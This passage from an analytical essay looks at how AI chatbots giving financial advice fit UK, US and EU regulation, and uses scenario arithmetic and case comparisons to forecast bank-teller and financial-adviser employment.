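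Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, disputes the last row, after asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. The disagreement is about whether regulation should depend on a tool's purpose or on the content of its answers. A reply that tells one person to put a stated sum in a stated fund looks very much like a personal recommendation. But the law covers only firms that carry on a regulated activity as a business, and a chatbot company sells a general tool that also writes poems and fixes code. That defence would weaken if the company took payment for sending users to particular investment products, as Mills expects business models to start doing.

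Many users don't know whether regulation protects them when AI gives them financial advice. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports an FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 people in which only 40 percent knew they had no formal route to compensation if a general chatbot gave them bad investment advice. In a smaller FCA survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it, 44 percent of the younger respondents believed financial information from AI was regulated.

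So far, the FCA has responded by asking AI companies to add clear disclaimers when their tools give financial information. Its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, made the request in October 2026 without setting a deadline. Disclaimers would help people understand the risk, but would also make it harder for them to claim later that the company had promised advice.

Members of the House of Lords had already pressed the FCA on whether it should regulate tools such as ChatGPT (Hughes, 2026, *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*). Mills recommended a review of general chatbots within three to six months, and later new powers for the FCA. The regulator is acting on six of the seven recommendations. But Sara Woodroffe, who heads its consumer investments work, said it would not push for new legislation (Professional Adviser, 2026, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change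 on AI*). The Treasury decides where the FCA's remit ends. So far, the two have only agreed to study together how AI affects it (HM Treasury, 2026).

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) notes that AI developers can use their market power to pass liability on to the companies that deploy their systems, although those companies are often in a worse position to prevent harm. The FCA holds an advice firm responsible for the results of a service built on someone else's model, and the firm may not be able to recover the cost of any harm from the developer.

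US law is less settled. The 1940 act covers people who advise on securities for pay, but it excludes publishers. In 1985 the Supreme Court read that exclusion to cover newsletters that give every reader the same advice. A chatbot that asks about your mortgage and your children doesn't fit the newsletter category well, but a $20 monthly subscription for every kind of question doesn't look much like payment for investment advice. A chatbot company could argue that it is a publisher or that it isn't paid for investment advice, and an unhappy customer could dispute either claim.

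The SEC has mostly relied on existing rules to cover AI. In 2023 it proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in software that steers investors, which would have raised the cost of automated recommendations. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 its head of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have written to the SEC's chairman to ask how he views AI agents that advise and trade for retail brokers' customers, and who will hold AI developers accountable (summarized in Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*).

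In the EU, as in Britain, a firm needs authorisation to make personal investment recommendations. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, told investment firms in 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In 2025 it warned the public that no financial regulator authorises or supervises general AI tools.

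In practice, a general chatbot can give personal advice without a licence in all three places, and millions of people already get it.

### Which delays regulation explains

Regulation can't explain the rise in the number of US advisers. The law let software compete from the start, but software failed to win most of the customers it competed for. Regulation also explains little about branches or tellers.

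Regulation best explains why British banks offered so little automated advice between 2013 and 2026 to small savers, the people forecasters expected robo-advisers to serve. Only about 9 percent of British adults still take traditional advice. Banks might have held back anyway to protect their deposits, so regulation is probably one of two large causes.

Regulation also seems to have made licensed firms more careful with AI, though few of them complain about it. Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally responsible for what their firms do. Mills received 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing that principle, though firms did want to know how to apply it. Mills thinks it works well when a person makes the decisions but comes under strain when software acts alone. Established firms have an interest in rules that newcomers must also meet, so their support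 is weaker evidence than it seems.

The firms have a better complaint about fairness. They told Mills they can't give customers the personal suggestions that chatbots give freely. This suggests the rules now move advice from licensed firms to unlicensed tools more than they prevent it.

Licences still matter when a tool acts on its advice, because buying and selling investments for customers requires one in the US, Britain and the EU. A chatbot company can avoid needing its own licence by connecting its users to a licensed broker, but the broker is then responsible for the trades and has a reason to limit what the software may do.

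## What the episode implies for forecasts of how fast AI spreads

Language models have prompted new forecasts about tellers, advisers and many other workers. The forecasters of 2013 to 2016 made several mistakes that are easy to repeat. Some of these can be corrected with simple arithmetic.

### Exposure and job losses

Frey and Osborne never claimed to predict how many jobs employers would cut, but researchers have since tested whether their automation scores predict job losses. In *Behind the headline number*, the economists Coelli and Borland (2019) compared the scores with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018, testing only whether occupations with higher scores did worse than others. The scores added no predictive power once they accounted for an older classification of jobs as routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive.

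Coelli and Borland also found problems in the labels assigned by hand that the scores were based on. The Oxford group labelled 37 of its 70 occupations as fully automatable, including accountants and auditors, whose listed tasks include interviewing staff. The group also assumed that all the data a computer might need would be available. But 12 of the 13 non-routine cognitive jobs it labelled automatable rated average or higher for "getting information", so the assumption left out part of the work. Robo-advisers had the same weakness, because their questionnaires missed much of the information a good portfolio depends on.

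In a later test, the Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, looked at 73 occupations between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 2.6 percent in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group and 6.3 percent in the medium-risk group, and rose by 1.9 percent in the low-risk group. Low-risk jobs did best, as expected, but medium-risk jobs did worse than high-risk ones.

The Chicago Fed also used a newer score of how much AI can help with an occupation's work, based on how people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Telemarketers scored 40 percent and financial advisers 35 percent, but telemarketing jobs fell by 50.7 percent while adviser jobs rose by 28.7 percent. The data are rough, since they also show a 78.7 percent drop in jobs for physician assistants, a fast-growing occupation, probably because of a change in classification. Still, it would be hard to predict such different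 job changes from such similar scores.

### When customers stop needing the task

Task-based scores also miss cases where customers stop needing a task that nobody has automated. Digital cameras made film developing unnecessary, and US jobs for photographic process workers fell from 86,300 in 2004 to 28,800 in 2014.

Phones similarly reduced trips to the bank. Schickling reports that the share of bank customers who used branches as their main channel fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025. A forecaster who went through a teller's duties one by one in 2007 would have concluded that software could count money and read cheques, which cash machines could already do, but would also have needed to ask whether customers would keep visiting branches.

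### What people say they will do

A.T. Kearney's survey measured intentions, and 14 percent of its respondents said they were extremely or very likely to use a robo-adviser. In 2020, robo-advisers managed roughly $230 billion, or about 0.6 percent of the approximately $39 trillion in US investable assets that the firm's own figures imply. Much of the problem with forecasting from the survey is that it counted people, while the share of assets counts dollars.

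Stated intentions can also lead forecasters to underestimate how fast AI will spread. Affluent investors who tell Cerulli that they want access to a human adviser are stating a preference without paying for it. Surveys of behaviour are a better starting point. In the Verasight survey, only about one in five of those who had used AI for their finances had made a specific investment because of it.

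### Early growth and the S-shaped curve

Most new products grow quickly while few people have them and slow down as the remaining customers become harder to win. A common way to describe this is the logistic curve,

A(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀))),

where A is the amount in use at time t, K is the ceiling, b sets the speed, and t₀ is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is b × (1 − A ÷ K). When A is tiny, growth is close to b and the curve looks exponential. At half the ceiling, growth has dropped to half of b.

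A forecaster with only early data can't tell which growth curve adoption will follow. The curves below all pass through Cerulli's figure of $18.7 billion in assets at US robo-advisers in 2015 and the $230 billion of 2020.

| Assumed ceiling, K | Speed, b | Half the ceiling reached, t₀ | Assets in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0.62 | 2020.3 | $475 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0.55 | 2022.2 | $820 billion |
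| $3 trillion | 0.52 | 2024.8 | $1.6 trillion |
| None (exponential) | 0.50 | Never | $2.8 trillion |

The values of b are similar, but the results for 2025 differ by a factor of six. The ceiling therefore has to come from another source, such as an estimate of how many people have money to invest and would let software manage it.

Assets in Vanguard's hybrid service grew by 47 percent a year between early 2016 and February 2019, and by about 21 percent a year from then until June 2026, when they reached $456 billion. At the earlier rate, they would have reached about $2 trillion. Rising markets account for some of the growth, so assets overstate how fast adoption grew. Vanguard's two services together hold $487 billion, so if hybrid advice counts, the $500 billion ceiling is almost certainly too low.

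### Estimating the steps separately

The failed forecasts often went straight from one fact, such as a growth rate or a list of tasks, to an outcome. A better forecast gives a separate estimate and range for how much of the work software could do, how much of that work firms and customers will let it do, what happens to the price, and how demand responds. It also specifies the data series and the date so that others can score it. Frey and Osborne's 0.58 probability of computerisation for financial advisers would have been consistent with almost any outcome.

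Tellers in 2016 provide a test. The official count was then 502,700. The estimates below draw on evidence that was available at the time.

| Assumption for 2016 to 2025 | Mild case | Middle case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of counter work that software could do | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Share of that work that moves to software | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Tellers per branch, compared with 2016 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
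| Effect of lower prices on demand | None | None | None |
| Branches, compared with 2016 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Tellers in 2025 | 427,000 | 361,000 | 273,000 |

The first row is a judgement based on what products could do in 2015. In the second row, the middle figure implies that tellers per branch fall by about a fifth in nine years, close to the pace Bessen found for 1988 to 2004. Since there is no price to cut, demand depends on how many branches banks keep. In the middle case, the number of branches keeps falling by about 1 percent a year, as it did between the peak and 2014. The severe case uses Jenkins's milder scenario, a 20 percent fall.

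The actual number in 2025 was 339,200. The middle case was about 6 percent too high. The official projection implied about 468,000 by then, which was 38 percent too high and outside the range.

This test favours the method, because anyone choosing the assumptions today knows the answer. A forecaster in 2016 who believed the usual story about cash machines might have assumed that branches would grow at Bessen's rate of 2.3 percent a year. The middle case would then have given about 486,000 tellers, which is less accurate than the official projection. Splitting up the estimate still requires that judgement, but it shows that the forecast depended on whether banks would keep opening branches, which people could have argued about in 2016.

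### Advisers to 2035

The same approach works for advisers with two changes. Advisers charge a price, so lower fees can attract clients. Clients can also leave for software altogether, which is the kind of change that official forecasters underestimated for tellers. The calculation is

jobs in 2035 = 299,400 × hours per client × (1 − fee cut)^(−elasticity) × (1 + other growth) × (1 − share who leave).

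| Assumption for 2025 to 2035 | Good for advisers | Middle case | Bad for advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adviser hours that AI could take over | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of those hours that firms actually save | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Hours per client, compared with 2025 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Fall in fees | 15% | 15% | 28% |
| Demand elasticity | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Growth in demand for other reasons | 33% | 20% | 10% |
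| Share of clients who leave for software | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Adviser jobs in 2035 | 391,000 | 258,000 | 120,000 |
| Change from 2025 | +31% | −14% | −60% |

The middle case assumes that preparation and paperwork take half of an adviser's time. It is unclear how much of that time firms are saving, but advisers are adopting AI tools. The newsletter *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* (2026) reports that Jump, the leading AI note-taker for advisers, claims about 27,000 users, or nearly a tenth of US advisers, in a product category about three years old. Fees fall by the full saving in the good case but by only half of it in the other two, because traditional fees have hardly moved so far. The 33 percent growth in demand comes from McKinsey's forecast of a shortage, and the 10 percent is roughly how much the occupation grew between 2016 and 2025. The elasticities and the share of clients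 who leave are guesses.

In the two outer cases, every assumption is wrong in the same direction. That would be very unlikely if the assumptions were independent, but a much more capable AI would both save more hours and draw away more clients. The bad case therefore deserves more weight than multiplying the separate odds would suggest.

The middle case depends most on how many clients leave. If 30 percent leave instead of 10 percent, it falls from 258,000 advisers to about 200,000. No other single change within the table's ranges takes it below 226,000, and no single change raises it to the official projection of 303,500, though two together could. A modest fall therefore looks somewhat more likely than the small rise officially projected, but official projections of adviser numbers have missed in both directions. The round starting in 2014 was too high. The round starting in 2018, reported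 by the trade magazine Financial Advisor, projected 290,800 advisers in 2028, and the count had passed that by 2025.

In the middle case, adviser employment falls by about 42,000 over the decade, but hardly anyone needs to be laid off. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 17,100 adviser openings a year, nearly all to replace people who retire or change occupation. The decline would cut that to about 12,500 a year, roughly half of the 24,100 in O*NET's earlier projection. Most of the effect would fall on beginners. A steady decline would leave about 278,000 advisers in 2030. If the same official series still shows more than 300,000 then, the middle case is probably too pessimistic.

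### The case that AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that after models improve, companies still have to build useful products from them, and people and organisations have to change how they work, which happens at a human pace. Similarly, factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings around the motors.

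The bank evidence fits this fairly well. Banks had cash machines for decades before teller jobs fell, and the steepest losses came years after people could deposit cheques with their phones. Schickling argues that AI is still in its cash-machine phase, taking over tasks without changing the structure of work. Mobile banking also needed changes outside technology, including a 2000 law that made electronic signatures as valid as ink. Schickling adds that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has generally kept pace with employment in other occupations, and that the recent slowdown in hiring is broad. Schickling's employer sells human advice, but anyone can check these claims against public data.

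The weakness in this argument is that the obstacles robo-advisers met may not apply to the next technology.

| Obstacle for robo-advisers | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|
| Winning a client cost more than the fees brought in | No, because more than a billion people already use AI |
| Software couldn't discuss a debt or a divorce | Mostly no, though models often don't ask unless told to |
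| General advice left clients to place their own trades | Less and less, though trading still needs a licensed firm |
| Older people held most of the money and avoided the software | Yes, for now |
| Clients wanted someone to calm them in a falling market | Unknown |

### The case that AI will spread quickly

The first three rows contain the main argument for fast diffusion. A chatbot company doesn't have to win each customer separately, and an improvement to the model reaches all of its users at once.

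Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies better to firms than to customers. A customer can stop visiting a branch in a week, while a bank needs years to reorganise its branches. Photo labs could not control how fast people bought digital cameras. If clients start taking their questions to a chatbot, the slow pace at which advice firms change their procedures will matter little.

So far, though, few clients seem to have left their advisers for a chatbot, and a chatbot can reach a billion people without managing their savings. The most useful number to watch would be the rate at which existing clients close their accounts, rather than the number of people who ask a chatbot about money. For new savers who have never had an adviser, the case for fast adoption is stronger than the case for slow adoption. For the clients who pay most of advisers' fees, slow adoption still fits the evidence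 better.

### Whether advisers are a typical case

People discuss advisers and bank branches because they lasted when forecasters expected them not to. Drawing lessons about AI from those cases alone would understate how often predicted automation happens. In the Chicago Fed's data, advisers had the largest increase in jobs of the 18 medium-risk occupations, a group that shrank on average.

| Occupation | Period | Change in jobs | Change a year |
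|---|---|---|---|
| US photographic process workers | 2004–2014 | −67% | −10% |
| US travel agents | About two decades from 2000 | Roughly −50% | About −3% |
| US bank tellers | 2016–2025 | −33% | −4.3% |
| Call center workers, worldwide | December 2023 to 2026 | −5.3% | About −2% |
| US financial advisers | 2016–2025 | +10% | +1.1% |
| US heavy truck drivers | 2012–2023 | About +29% | +2.4% |

Travel agents are a useful counterexample, though they were not chosen at random either. They resemble financial advisers more than bank tellers do, because they also gave personal recommendations. Customers learned to book flights and hotels online, and airlines stopped paying the standard commission on tickets, so agents lost the routine work and the income from it. Many of those who remain arrange cruises, group tours and complicated trips. If financial advice went the same way, far fewer advisers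 would remain, and they would handle difficult cases and wealthy clients.

Call centers are the best current comparison because their workers mostly talk, which is what language models do. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after 62 quarters without a year-over-year decline. In middle-income countries, call center jobs stalled or fell after ChatGPT appeared while other office work kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, and call center operators have an interest in telling investors that AI will save them money.

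The essay *Where will call center workers go* argues that the number of calls is nearly fixed, so cheaper calls won't create many more of them. It estimates that a human call costs $2 to $10 and an AI call costs pennies. It explains AI's slow start by pointing to companies that dismissed staff and soon rehired them. In terms of the adviser calculation, the elasticity is close to zero and the price cut is very large.

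Some economists expect AI to help call centers in poorer countries. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent, and Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia thinks AI could similarly make it easier to move work between countries. That could protect some workers, but so far the number of call center workers worldwide has kept falling.

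Call center jobs are also still declining slowly, at about 2 percent a year. Teller jobs shrank at that pace until 2016, when losses sped up, so it would have been premature to conclude in 2015 that tellers were managing well.

### How US official forecasters treat AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment by extending historical patterns and then adjusting some occupations by hand. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, by the Bureau economists Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), explains when the Bureau makes these adjustments. It projected a 23.6 percent fall in employment of photographic process workers between 2004 and 2014 because digital cameras were already replacing film. It made no adjustment for truck drivers because it considered self-driving trucks too uncertain. Truck driver jobs then grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

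Machovec and colleagues present both decisions as sound, but only the one on truck drivers was. Photo jobs fell by 67 percent, almost three times the projected loss, even though the forecasters had identified the right technology in time. The Bureau also badly underestimated the loss of teller jobs. Two cases don't prove a pattern, but they suggest that the Bureau's caution leads to the largest errors when customers change their habits.

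The 2025 paper cited a survey in which only 5.9 percent of robo-adviser users were 60 or older, and reasoned that an ageing population would prefer human advisers. This reasoning supported the projection of 17 percent growth for advisers, which the Bureau has since cut to 1 percent. The paper treated older people's habits as fixed, though people who are 55 now and use a chatbot will be 65 in 2035.

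The Bureau of Labor Statistics has become more open about the limits of its method. In the technical note to its August 2026 projections, it warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past. Because the projections assume full employment in the final year, they would show more output but the same number of jobs if AI raised productivity equally in every industry. The Bureau could enter different productivity gains for different industries, but it has no data to base them on. It adjusts for AI only when it has convincing evidence, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

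The Bureau of Labor Statistics also ranks occupations by exposure to AI in a separate publication, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which combines five outside sources. According to TechInformed, three compare AI's abilities with job tasks, and two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The top group contains 206 occupations, including web developers, whose jobs the Bureau expects to grow by nearly 4 percent by 2035, and customer service representatives, whose jobs it expects to fall by 5 percent.

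The Bureau warns readers not to treat the categories as estimates of adoption or job losses. The categories only rank occupations relative to one another, and they don't separate AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. The three theoretical sources assume AI is no more capable than it was in mid-2023, years before ChatGPT could make purchases for its users. All five sources treat a job as a bundle of independent tasks, so they don't account for changes in what customers need.

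The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of a 5 percent fall in US customer service jobs over ten years looks cautious next to a 5.3 percent fall in call center jobs worldwide in under three years. The groups differ, since many customer service representatives work in shops and offices, but the comparison will be worth repeating when the Bureau publishes its next projections in 2027.

### The share price fall of February 2026

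Investors made their own forecast on 10 February 2026, when wealth managers' shares fell after Altruist, a company that holds client accounts for independent advisers, added tax planning to its AI tool, Hazel. Schwab, Raymond James and LPL Financial, a large network of advisers, each fell more than 7 percent, their worst day since April according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool* (2026). Reuters' *US brokerages fall as AI-driven rout extends to financials* reported that the brokerage Stifel fell 6.5 percent and Morgan Stanley, a more varied business, fell 2.8 percent.

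*Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* argues that the press misread the event. Hazel is a tool for advisers, made by a company that depends on them, so it was very unlikely to be meant to replace them. The newsletter says investors had instead noticed that Altruist was becoming a serious rival to the firms that hold advisers' client accounts. This explanation fits Schwab and LPL better than Stifel, which the newsletter doesn't list among those firms. Neil Sipes of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Altruist expands Hazel AI with tax planning capabilities*, saw a wider fear that fees would fall and that competition would take away any savings from AI.

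A one-day fall of 8 percent sounds dramatic but requires only a small change of mind. A simple valuation is

share price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth).

If investors want a 9 percent return and expect payouts to grow by 5 percent a year forever, cutting the growth estimate to 4.65 percent lowers the share price by 8 percent. About a month later, LPL's shares were down 22 percent. On the same assumptions, that fall implies investors still expected the firm to grow, but by 3.9 percent a year.

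The losses did not quickly reverse. LPL's shares were down 21 percent for the year by 1 July (Kelly, 2026, *AI fears dog broker-dealer shares in 2026*). In September the sector had a second sell-off linked to new technology, this time Meta's Muse (Kelly, 2026, *Fear of Meta’s Muse whacks share prices of financial advice firms*). Investors' worry therefore seems lasting, though interest rates and the wider market also affect share prices over several months.

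Share prices have an advantage over consultants' forecasts because investors lose money when they are wrong. But share prices reflect expected profits, which could move differently from advisers' jobs. If fees fell by a third and clients stayed, firms would earn much less but employ almost as many advisers. If AI replaced half the advisers and fees held up, profits would rise sharply. A fall in share prices is therefore better evidence that investors expect lower fees than that they expect fewer advisers.
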